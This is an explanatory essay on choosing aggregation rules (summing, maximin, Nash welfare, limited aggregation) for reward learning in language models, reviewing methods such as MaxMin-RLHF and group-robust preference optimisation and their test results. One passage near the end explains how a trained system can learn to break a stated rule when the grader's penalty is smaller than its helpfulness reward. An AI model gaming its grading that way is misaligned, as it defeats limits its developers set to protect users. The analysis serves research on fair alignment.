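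If developers train the model on comparisons from annotators who follow Aggregate Relevant Claims, each response wins one of its two comparisons. All three then have the same Borda score, so the fitted model would give them equal rewards. A policy trained with Nash learning would give each response a third of the time, so it would sometimes save the fingers and let the person die. The philosopher Campbell Brown makes a similar proposal, which would permit every option in a cycle. Mann rejects it because letting someone die to cure headaches seems just as wrong with three options as with two.

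A developer could instead generate a few responses, work out who would gain and lose under each, and apply Mann's rule to the whole list. But in reinforcement learning the system can produce any text, so the list has no obvious limit and might include a response disastrous for everyone. If we measured each person's claims from their worst outcome on that list, almost every claim would be strong enough to count, and the rule would again amount to summing. If the developer fixed the list in advance, each response could have a single score, but that score would depend on which alternatives the developer had included.

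The problem of the menu does not arise when a developer is choosing between just two manners for a chatbot to release. If she knew roughly how much each user stood to gain or lose, she could apply Aggregate Relevant Claims directly to that choice, without building it into the reward model.

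## What must be known about people before another rule can be used?

To apply limited aggregation or any other rule, a developer has to find out how much each user stands to gain or lose. Summing also requires comparing gains and losses between people, maximin requires comparing how well off people are, and Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero point for each person's welfare.

### What each rule compares

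Suppose Ann has a utility of 5 under option X and 2 under option Y, while Ben has 6 under X and 8 under Y. The sum, maximin and Nash welfare all rank X above Y. The table shows how these rules rank the options when we describe the same two people with different numbers.

| Change to the numbers | Ann and Ben under X | Ann and Ben under Y | Sum | Maximin | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 6 | 2, 8 | X | X | X |
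| Multiply Ben's by 3 | 5, 18 | 2, 24 | Y | X | X |
| Add 10 to Ann's | 15, 6 | 12, 8 | X | Y | Y |
| Square everyone's | 25, 36 | 4, 64 | Y | X | X |

Tripling Ben's numbers raises his gain from Y from 2 to 6, which outweighs Ann's loss of 3, so the sum favours Y. Adding 10 to Ann's numbers instead leaves her loss at 3, so the sum still favours X. But Ben is now the worst off, so maximin favours Y, which he prefers. Nash welfare also switches to Y, because it compares proportional changes and Ann now loses a fifth of her utility rather than three-fifths.

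We can trust a rule's ranking only if we have a reason to prefer one set of numbers to another, or if both sets give the same ranking. Economists therefore ask which changes to the numbers leave a rule's ranking the same, and call the answer an invariance condition. In the next table, a and aᵢ are positive, and a subscript i means that the number can differ from person to person.

| Rule | Ranking stays the same if we replace each uᵢ with | What we must be able to compare |
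|---|---|---|
| Sum-ranking | a·uᵢ + bᵢ | Differences in utility between people |
| Maximin and leximin | h(uᵢ), for any increasing function h | Levels of utility between people |
| Generalized Gini rule | a·uᵢ + b | Both differences and levels |
| Nash welfare | aᵢ·uᵢ | Nothing between people, but each person needs a meaningful zero |

Squaring everyone's numbers doesn't change which option maximin picks, because everyone's numbers change in the same way. Changing only one person's scale can change the choice. For example, multiplying only Ann's numbers by 10 would make maximin switch to Y. Rules that compare only the sizes of people's losses, such as the simplest form of limited aggregation, are unaffected by the same changes as the sum.

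If we allowed each person's utilities to be transformed by a different increasing function, only people's rankings would be left. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule using only rankings can satisfy a few modest conditions when there are three or more options. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, cite d'Aspremont and Gevers for the view that this problem arises because we can't compare such utilities between people.

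### What choices leave out

We can't find the zero of a person's utilities from comparisons, just as we can't find the zero of a reward model's scores. Adding the same amount to all of her utilities would change none of her choices (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Correlated Reward Models*). Someone whose life goes badly whatever the chatbot says may make the same choices as someone whose life goes well. So we can't learn from any number of comparisons whether Ann is worse off than Ben.

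A developer who wants to use maximin or Nash welfare therefore needs other evidence, such as people's health or income, or a convention. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues set each person's average utility across the options to zero, which suits their purpose of predicting choices but would be a strange way to decide who is badly off. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, avoid comparing utility levels by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how far it falls short of what it would get from a system trained for that group alone. Adding a constant to a group's utilities doesn't change its regret, so only differences in utility have to be comparable across groups. However, this method gives no extra weight to people who are badly off to begin with.

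Even differences are hard to learn from anonymous comparisons. A 70–30 split between two responses may mean that everyone shares an uncertain preference, or it may mean that people are firmly divided. The same split can also occur when 40% of people always pick the more popular response and the other 60% have no preference but pick at random because the form doesn't allow ties.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish such populations. Asking the same person twice helps, because answers from two different people disagree 42% of the time in all three cases, while the rate for two answers from one person varies. It is 42% if everyone is uncertain, zero if people are firmly divided, and 30% if the form hides ties. The gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement, provided people don't simply remember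 and repeat their first answer. A button for ties would then show how many people have no preference. But a firm preference can still be trivial. Someone may always choose the slightly funnier answer and lose almost nothing when she gets the other.

### Recovering the average

A developer who only wants to maximise the sum of people's utilities can sometimes avoid measuring how strong their preferences are by assuming that their disagreements are symmetric. Aouad and colleagues show that, in a model with normally distributed features, the standard fit gives least weight to the people with the strongest preferences, whose choices are the most predictable. Their Sign Estimator chooses scores to rank the chosen response first in as many comparisons as possible, rather than to match how often people choose each response, so it follows the majority on each pair where it can. If people's utilities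 are symmetric around the average, the response that wins a majority also has the higher average utility.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated users modelled on real people, without assuming symmetry. Its rankings disagreed with the population's average preferences 8% of the time, compared with 12% for the standard fit. The angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights fell from 63 degrees to 41.

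The Sign Estimator gives no special protection to the worst off. When it succeeds, it recovers the average, so it permits every harm that summing permits. When a few people lose a great deal while many gain a little, utilities aren't symmetric, so it may not recover the average. In the earlier example, with groups of ninety and ten people, when each of the ten loses 1.0, the sum favours manner B but most comparisons favour A, so the Sign Estimator would choose A, as the standard fit does.

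### One comparison per person, or two

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) instead assume that each person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, with each person having their own weights. They scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to one.

If the developer can ask about any mix of features and has an unlimited supply of people, one comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the largest sum. If one person were asked about every possible mix, the mixes she accepted would average out to a fixed multiple of her own weights. That multiple is the same for everyone, so the developer can still recover the population's average weights from the answers when each person gets only one randomly chosen question. The earlier proof that pooled comparisons can't identify the average doesn't apply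 here, because the scaling rules out people who simply care more than others about everything.

An egalitarian also needs to know how utilities vary between people, and one comparison each can't show that. Consider two populations and two possible responses:

| | Formal response | Humorous response |
|---|---|---|
| First population | Half have 1, half have −1 | Everyone has 0 |
| Second population | Everyone has 0 | Half have 1, half have −1 |

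In the first population, half the people like formality, half dislike it equally, and nobody cares about humour. In the second, people are divided over humour and nobody cares about formality. If people with no preference choose at random, every comparison splits evenly in both populations. Maximin favours the humorous response in the first population and the formal one in the second, but the developer can't tell from single comparisons which population she has.

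Asking the same person two questions can tell the two populations apart. We first ask whether she prefers a plain response or one that is formal and slightly humorous, then whether she prefers the plain response or one that is formal and slightly solemn. In the first population, everyone prefers either both alternatives to the plain response or neither. In the second, everyone prefers exactly one. Answers to each question on its own still split evenly in both populations.

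Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, so a developer could calculate the result of any rule that uses these utilities. One question per person is enough if we ask whether they strongly prefer one response to another. Almost any definition of "strongly" works, provided everyone uses the same one. In the example, half of the first population strongly prefer the formal response to the plain one, and nobody in the second does.

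These results still assume that we can compare people, because the scaling gives everyone's weights the same overall size. In the model, one person can lose a thousand times as much from a change as her neighbour gains, but only if the neighbour cares far more about something else than about this change. If he has little at stake in anything the chatbot does, the scaling will exaggerate his interests relative to hers.

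### Choosing from three

We can also tell a divided population from an indifferent one by letting each person choose the best of three responses. Suppose half of a population have utilities of 3, 0 and −3 for a short, a medium and a long answer, and the other half have the reverse. Every comparison between two of the answers splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about length. But if we offer all three, and people choose with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley–Terry model, about 48% pick the short answer, 48% the long one and 5% the medium one. In an indifferent population, each answer would get a third of the choices.

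Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that one such choice per person can identify the full distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the noise has the same form and size for everyone, that the responses vary enough, and that the responses people see don't depend on their preferences. It also needs an unlimited number of people.

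With limited data, three-way choices had a modest advantage over two-way choices. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and let each user answer once. Their method inferred types of user from the answers, and they trained a separate model for each type. With three-way choices, the best model for each of the two opposed groups predicted its preferences correctly 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% for two-way choices. Models trained on plentiful data from correctly labelled groups reached 76% and 77%.

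Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a similar result for utilities that follow a normal distribution. Choices between two responses can't reveal how people's utilities for different responses are correlated, but choices among three can. These correlations matter to anyone concerned about the worst off, because people who suffer several mild harms end up worse off than if those harms were spread across more people.

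People can't easily exaggerate how much they care in a choice of this kind, because each choice counts once. They can still misreport what they want, for example by choosing their second favourite to keep out a response they hate. A question about whether a preference is strong is easier to abuse, because anyone who knows a yes carries extra weight can say yes every time.

### How quickly people answer

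A quick answer may be a sign of a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that people draw this inference about one another when they bargain. Psychologists often explain the link between speed and strength of preference with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for the two options accumulates until it reaches a threshold. This tends to happen faster when the difference in utility is larger.

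Comparisons split evenly in both of the populations described earlier. In the first, half the people gain 3 units from B relative to A and half lose 1. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3. If the threshold is high enough that people rarely choose the worse option, someone with 3 units at stake decides about three times as fast as someone with 1. The faster answers therefore favour B in the first population and A in the second, as does the sum of gains and losses.

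Echenique and colleagues prove that the population's average utility can be recovered from choices and response times, even if each anonymous person answers only once. They assume that everyone has the same decision threshold. If Ann is more cautious than Ben, she takes longer to decide even when she has as much at stake, so her caution can look like a weak preference. The time people take to read two long responses also adds noise, although Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for it.

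The method was tested on data from 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The angle between the estimated and actual average preferences was about 6.5 degrees with choices alone and under 4 degrees with response times added. The choices were short and simple. The method also recovers only the average, so it helps a developer who wants to sum utilities but not one who wants to protect the worst off.

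Anyone who knows the rule can also exaggerate the strength of their preference by clicking at once. Suppose the threshold is 1, so an indifferent person takes one unit of time on average. Echenique and colleagues' formula gives an answer after one unit a weight of about 0.16 and an answer after a tenth of a unit a weight of 9, nearly sixty times as much. A bored annotator who clicks without reading would therefore also seem to have a very strong preference.

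### Ratings and exaggeration

The most direct way to learn how much people care is to ask them for a score. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that even unlimited, error-free rankings can leave a trained system far short of the best one available, and conclude that some tasks will need human scores. Their proof concerns one measure of quality across many questions, and treats the questions as voters. The same difficulty arises when the voters are people, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another.

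Adding up scores assumes that a one-point difference means the same to everyone. If Ann uses the whole scale from 0 to 10 and Ben only uses 6 to 8, her preferences can count five times as much as his. Stretching everyone's scores to run from 0 to 10 would make someone who finds the worst response slightly dull count as much as someone for whom it is a disaster. For maximin, a given score must mean the same level of well-being for everyone, which is a stronger assumption about how people use the top and bottom of the scale.

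Scores also give people the most room to exaggerate. Suppose 99 people honestly rate A at 8 and B at 6, and one honestly rates A at 7 and B at 8. Every rule in the next table then favours A. The table shows what happens if that last person falsely rates A at 0.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-ranking | 792 | 602 | A |
| Worst-tenth average | 7.2 | 6 | A |
| Maximin | 0 | 6 | B |
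| Nash welfare | 0 | More than 0 | B |

He can overrule everyone else under maximin and Nash welfare, even though he has only one point at stake. But if his 0 were sincere, the ratings would be the same, and he would be the kind of victim those rules are meant to protect. A developer who relies on ratings alone can't let a single victim block a choice without letting a single liar do the same. Using the worst-tenth average prevents the liar from deciding the outcome, but for the same reason it would fail to protect the victim here.

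Summing the scores is safer when one person lies, but not when many do. Suppose that all hundred people in the example of ninety and ten give their preferred manner a 10 and the other a 0. The scores then record only which manner each person prefers, and manner A wins by 900 points to 100, even though each of the ten loses ten times as much from it as each of the ninety gains. To protect the ten, the developer would need evidence that people can't change by exaggerating, such as what happens to users like them under each manner.

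## What happened when other rules were built into reward learning?

Developers seldom have such evidence about individual users, so most attempts to replace pooling work with groups of annotators. These methods fit a reward model to each group's comparisons, treat the fitted rewards as the group's utilities, and apply a different aggregation rule to them.

### Training for the worst-served group

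Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied maximin to groups in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first proved that a single reward model must fit some groups badly. The gap between the pooled reward and a group's own reward is at least proportional to ε(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the comparisons and ε increases with how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. This minimum gap is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

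MaxMin-RLHF trains the system to maximise the lowest group average of r_g(x, y), where r_g is the fitted reward of group g, minus the usual penalty for departing from the starting model.

1. Decide how many groups there are, and start with a different reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model makes her recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its own annotators, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
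4. Estimate every group's average reward under the current system, and update the system to raise the lowest.
5. Repeat step 4, since a different group may now be the lowest.

In a small test, GPT-2 learned to write film reviews for a population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Trained with a single reward, it wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. With MaxMin-RLHF, it wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case for maximin, because a short positive review satisfies both groups.

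The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with different written preferences. The clustering correctly sorted the 60 simulated annotators into their two groups after four rounds. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but with only 42% accuracy, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained systems on three pairs of groups, and GPT-4 judged how often each system's answers to 50 prompts beat the original model's. Each cell gives the win rates for the two groups in a pair.

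| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The middle row is a fairer baseline for MaxMin-RLHF than the last row. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even mix of annotators for MaxMin-RLHF, so comparing it with the last row changes the data as well as the rule. MaxMin-RLHF raises the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the last row without lowering the first group's. Over the middle row, the second group gains between 2 and 8 points and the first gains 1 or 2. With 50 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 points, so any one of the six gains over the middle row could be due to chance, although all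 six go the same way.

### When the worst-served group is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups roughly equally well only once the minority reached about 20%. It learns each group's reward only from that group's comparisons, and the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of those comparisons. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the bound is about ten times as large as it would be with the whole dataset.

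Their remedy is to assume that all groups judge responses by the same few traits but weigh those traits differently. If φ(x, y) is a list of a response's features, a matrix B condenses it into the traits, and w_g holds group g's weights, the group's reward is

r_g(x, y) = w_g · Bᵀφ(x, y).

SharedRep-RLHF first fits B and all the weights together, so everyone's comparisons help identify the traits. It then subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward where there is little data. Finally, it trains the system for the group with the lowest average, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

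In the new film-review test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mainly about a positive tone and a little about length. In a second test, where the system solved school mathematics problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred ones that explained the reasoning. The table shows the minority's win rate against a system trained with the groups' true rewards.

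| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report that SharedRep-RLHF improves the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. That figure comes from the mathematics test with a 5% minority, where the win rate was 20 percentage points higher. An unlucky training run may explain part of the gap, because MaxMin-RLHF did far worse there than with a 1% minority, despite having five times as much data from the group. With minorities of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better than SharedRep-RLHF on mathematics. Perhaps a group with enough data of its own is better off with a reward model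 that doesn't have to fit everyone else.

The method also depends on how much the groups have in common. In both tests, the majority and the minority shared a concern, length in one and correctness in the other. If the agreeable chatbot harmed the seven users in a way that nobody else minded, other people's comparisons would provide little information about that harm.

Both methods also compare reward levels between groups, but preference comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's rewards. If we added five points to all of one group's rewards, they would fit the comparisons equally well, but the group might no longer have the lowest average, and training would then stop giving it priority.

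### One set of estimates for several rules

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) treat choosing a rule and learning what each group wants as separate steps. Their example has three responses and two groups of equal size.

| | First group | Second group | Average | Nash welfare (product) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
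| Response C | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling the two groups' comparisons gives an even split between every two responses, so a single reward model has no basis for ranking the compromise, B, above the others. Summing the groups' utilities doesn't favor B either. But if we estimate each group's utilities separately, both Nash welfare and maximin choose B.

Their procedure fits a reward to each group, using shared traits much as SharedRep-RLHF does, and estimates a range of rewards consistent with the data. It then scores every candidate system by its welfare under the least favourable rewards in those ranges and picks the one with the highest score. A developer can measure welfare by average utility, Nash welfare or maximin. Using the least favourable rewards prevents a system from being chosen merely because there is little data about its answers, but it guards against estimation errors,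 not severe harms as such.

Zhong and colleagues prove that the chosen system's shortfall from the best achievable welfare shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each group. They assume that people answer honestly, that the developer knows which group each answer comes from, and that the comparisons cover the kinds of response the best system would give. They also add a constant to every reward to make all utilities positive, and acknowledge that a different constant may change which system is chosen, as it can under Nash welfare.

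### Equalising errors instead of rewards

We can avoid the problem of the zero by comparing how well the system has learned each group's preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation treats λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward of a response and adjusts the system so that these rewards predict people's choices. The standard method minimises the average prediction error across all the data, whereas the group-robust version minimises the average error for the group where it is highest.

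In each round, the algorithm draws a comparison and measures the system's error on it. It multiplies the weight of the comparison's group by an exponential function of that error, adjusted for the group's size, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then updates the system, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high. Groups that the system keeps getting wrong therefore gain influence on training.

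Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, the method reduced the error for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the gap between countries. They say it has no significant advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, and it may lower average performance.

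The system also receives the group's name as part of the prompt, so it can give one answer to Nigerians and another to Japanese. Improving the answers for one country need not make them worse for the others. The test shows that reweighting can stop training from neglecting a group, but not what happens when groups have to share one answer, which is when a majority can harm a minority.

Prediction error is also a poor measure of how badly off a group is. Suppose the members of one group split 60–40 on every question and those of another split 90–10. Even a perfect model has an average logarithmic error of 0.67 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. The objective depends only on the higher error, so the second group's error could double without affecting it. When one group disagrees internally, training can therefore neglect people in another group whom the system could serve better.

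### People hidden inside groups

A rule that protects the worst-off group may do nothing for a badly harmed person inside it. In the survey test, the "preferred" answer was always the most popular one in the country, so anyone who preferred a different answer counted as mistaken. MaxMin-RLHF likewise defines a group's preference as the average over its members.

The example of 10,000 users and an agreeable chatbot shows the effect. Seven people lose 1,000 units each, and everyone else gains one. We assume everyone starts at the same level and compare two ways of dividing the users.

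| Division | Average change in each group | Maximin over groups favours |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 5,000, with four victims in one and three in the other | +0.2 and +0.4 | Agreeable manner |
| The 70 users prone to mania, and the other 9,930 | −99.1 and +1 | Blunt manner |

Maximin over individuals would favour the blunt manner however we grouped them. With maximin over groups, the decision depends on whether the developer has put the people at risk in a group of their own. Clustering people by their choices may not identify that group, because its members may choose the same answers as everyone else.

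Smaller groups help expose individual losses but leave less data on each group, which is the weakness Mukherjee and colleagues found. A developer could instead group users by evidence of risk, such as a history of mania, and estimate what they stand to lose from health outcomes rather than comparisons. That would require sensitive information about users and would still miss anyone whose risk nobody had recognised.

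### Averaging before or after scoring

Another easily overlooked choice is whether to apply the rule to each group's average utility over many prompts or to each prompt separately. The choice makes no difference for a sum, but it can reverse the result for other rules. Suppose a system can either always give a compromise answer worth 0.4 to each of two groups, or alternate between an answer worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second and an answer worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second.

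| | Lowest of the groups' averages | Average of the lowest utility on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Always compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Alternate | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking turns is reasonable if the stakes are small and the same people get both kinds of answer, but not if a single bad answer can ruin someone. MaxMin-RLHF averages over prompts within each group and applies maximin only to the groups' averages. If a group gained one unit on each of 999 prompts and lost 500 units on one other, its average would rise by about 0.5, which would be treated as an improvement for the group. The person who sent the disastrous prompt may not be among those who gained.

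The same issue arises in Zhong and colleagues' example. Tossing a coin between A and C gives each group an average of 1/2, although one group always ends up with nothing. If we average first, Nash welfare therefore ranks the coin toss level with B. Their theorems on Nash welfare cover only systems that don't randomise.

Randomising also has advantages. Siddique and colleagues train systems to maximise a Gini total, and they prove that the best policy that randomises is at least as fair by that measure as the best one that doesn't. They also show why a system may need a record of what people have already received. Suppose one user has received 10 units and another none, and the Gini weights are 0.8 for the worse off and 0.2 for the better off. The system can now give 10 units to the second user or 5 to each. If we count only the new units, the equal split scores 5 and giving everything to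 the second user scores 2. If we include what they had before, the equal split scores 7 and giving everything to the second user scores 10.

In the related paper *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness requires applying the Gini weights to average returns. However, the method they derive maximises the average of the Gini scores of separate runs, which they treat as an equivalent goal. With the weights above, a process that is equally likely to give two users 10 and 0 or 0 and 10 scores 5 on the first measure and 2 on the second. The two measures agree if every run has the same outcome, but not in general.

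Their method adjusts a trained system's choices during use, without changing the system itself. A second model estimates how much each available action would add to the Gini total, given what everyone has received so far, and actions with high estimates become more likely to be chosen. In one test, an agent harvested four kinds of crop, each representing a party with its own utility. The table gives results for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

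| Method | Total reward | Reward from the worst-served crop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 700 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted during use | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the Gini total from the start | 483 | 52 |

The adjustment raised the total and made the overall distribution somewhat less unequal, but the worst-served crop still received almost nothing. Training on the Gini total gave that crop a substantial share but reduced the total reward by about 30%. When Siddique and colleagues used two other standard algorithms, even Gini training left the worst-served crop at or near zero. Writing a fairer rule into the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that training will produce a fairer system.

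### Answering in proportion to support

A developer could also have the model give each group's preferred response some of the time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose giving each response with a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't determine that share exactly, but they set an upper limit on it. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every alternative, so the share can't exceed the smallest share of people who prefer the response in any pairwise comparison. The method calculates this limit for each response and makes the probabilities proportional to the limits.

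In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red's worst result is 40%, blue's is 60% and green's is zero. The system would answer red 40% of the time and blue 60%, which matches the people's first choices exactly. With more responses, the match can be much looser. Kim and colleagues measure the match by finding the group whose favourite is most under-represented and dividing the probability of that favourite by the group's share of the population. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means some group never gets its first choice.

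On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, ordinary RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback both scored 0, while the proportional method scored 0.49. But its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. An extra parameter lets the developer move between the two by giving more probability to widely supported responses.

The results for language models were less clear. When Kim and colleagues trained a small model on questions about favourite colours, their method had a proportionality score of 0.09 and a win rate of 62%, compared with 0 and 86% for direct preference optimisation. On a larger dataset with simulated groups that wanted different styles, their method raised the score from 0.38 to 0.50 while barely reducing the win rate. Where the groups wanted different levels of expertise, it raised the score only from 0.13 to 0.14.

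Proportional answers limit what people can gain by lying. If a group with a share w of the population misreports its preferences, it can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2, which is 55% for a tenth of the population. But proportionality gives small groups little protection from severe harm, as does following one person chosen at random. In the earlier example with groups of ninety and ten people, the system would still use manner A nine times in ten.

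### Choosing whose feedback to collect

All these methods use comparisons that have already been collected, but a developer also decides whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* considers a developer who can get human answers to only a fifth of the comparisons and uses an AI model to predict the rest. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. A person's "utility" here is the accuracy of the training labels that represent her, not how well her life goes.

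The method, called WAPA, first has a small model guess every answer. Three stronger models then estimate how likely each guess is to be wrong. WAPA repeatedly picks the question whose true answer would add most to total welfare. Welfare is a sum of transformed accuracies, which can favour people with inaccurate labels and members of a chosen group. Given the models' estimates, this selection provably finds the best set of questions.

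The tests used synthetic personas with synthetic preferences. For the African personas, WAPA raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 90.2%, while choosing questions at random raised it to 85.5%. For the tenth of personas with the lowest accuracy, WAPA raised accuracy from 77.1% to 87.1%, while random questions raised it to 81.8%. Across four collections of personas, systems trained on the resulting labels achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought.

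Most of this improvement came from finding the AI model's mistakes and very little from the welfare function. On the two datasets where the researchers trained systems with different welfare settings, no measure of how well the systems predicted people's preferences changed by more than 0.13 percentage points. WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37 points.

One reason is that the personas started out with similar accuracy. Under the most inequality-averse setting in the main tests, a persona with 77% accuracy gets only about 26% more weight than one with 82%, apart from any priority for the chosen group. A non-additive rule matters most when a few people are far worse off than everyone else, and the test included no such people. The results are therefore weak evidence about severe harms, but they suggest that a developer with similar groups may gain more from better data than from a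 different rule.

### Win rates and severe harm

The results above measured win rates, prediction errors, the tone and length of reviews, or quantities such as crop yields. None measured severe harm to a person. A win rate counts a slightly better response as one win and a response that ruins someone's life as one loss. In the example of 10,000 users, the agreeable manner would have a win rate of 99.93% if every user could judge how it affected them.

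Simulated annotators make this problem worse. GPT-4 can rate an answer as too blunt for the character it is playing, but it doesn't suffer any financial loss or other harm from bad advice. The tests therefore give some evidence that a system can learn to satisfy a minority's tastes, but almost none about whether these rules protect people from severe harm.

Testing for rare harms also requires many more people. If seven users in 10,000 are vulnerable, a developer who recruits at random needs about 4,300 testers for a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable user. Recruiting people known to be at risk, with suitable safeguards, would be more efficient. It would also help to report the size of the worst losses alongside the win rate.

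### Limits that gains can't outweigh

A developer can also impose a fixed limit and improve the system only within it. In constrained training, one model scores how useful a response is and another scores how harmful it is. Training then maximises average usefulness while keeping average harm below a chosen level. A common way to do this is to maximise

usefulness − μ × harm,

and to raise μ whenever average harm exceeds the limit and lower it when harm is safely below.

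A limit on average harm does not protect any particular person. Seven losses of 1,000 units among 10,000 users average 0.7 per user, so a limit of 1 would allow them. Once μ settles at a finite value, the system again trades harm against usefulness at a fixed rate. A limit on how often severe harm occurs is better because gains to other people cannot offset the harm. But a limit of one severely harmful answer per million would still allow 800 of them in 800 million answers. To protect each person, the developer has to limit each person's loss, as Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed, which again requires knowing what each person stands to lose.

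Developers also write rules in words. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains limits that neither users nor businesses building on the models can lift. These limits resemble Nozick's side constraints more than a floor on utility, since a ban on helping to build biological weapons applies no matter how many users would find the answer interesting.

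A rule worded as absolute may not be absolute in training. If a grader deducts ten points for breaking a rule and adds up to twelve for helpfulness, the system can learn to break the rule when doing so gains more than ten points for helpfulness. The developer can prevent this by giving any response that breaks the rule the lowest possible score, however helpful it is, or by blocking such responses before they reach the user. Both measures depend on recognising violations. That is feasible for instructions on making a weapon, but much harder for an agreeable tone, which harms only some users.

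## Which rule do people choose, and should preferences be aggregated at all?

Developers have to defend their choice of rule or limit to the people it affects. They can start by finding out which rule those people would choose.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, gave American adults choices on which summing and Nash welfare disagree. In one scenario, three groups of 33 people would save money on each medical visit:

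| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Summing favours proposal two and Nash welfare favours proposal three. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. Participants had to pick "the best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw a bar chart whose total area represented the sum, boxes whose volumes represented the products, or both. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants.

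Among those who saw only numbers, 54% of answers matched Nash welfare and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched Nash welfare, even when the only chart represented the sum. The answers without charts are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people without charts picked it only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

These choices are better evidence for giving extra weight to the worst off than for multiplying utilities, because a prioritarian sum with square roots, ordinary Gini and maximin also favour proposal three. Moore and colleagues separately tested maximin and a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, and people preferred Nash welfare's choice when it differed from either. But the word "compromise" may have steered participants towards even outcomes. Each group also made up a third of the population and gained something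 under every proposal, so no participant had to weigh a severe loss to one person against small gains to many.

GPT-4 favoured Nash welfare over the sum even more often than people did. But when the two rules agreed on a proposal, GPT-4 often picked a different one, so developers can't assume that AI annotators share people's views about fair compromises. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules disagreed in only 89 of 12,600 cases in data from the Moral Machine, the online experiment about driverless cars.

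### Deaths against lesser burdens

Health policy offers more direct evidence, because officials have to weigh deaths against minor ailments. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, recalls that in 1990 a commission in Oregon proposed ranking treatments by their cost per year of healthy life gained, which placed capping teeth above treating terminal appendicitis.

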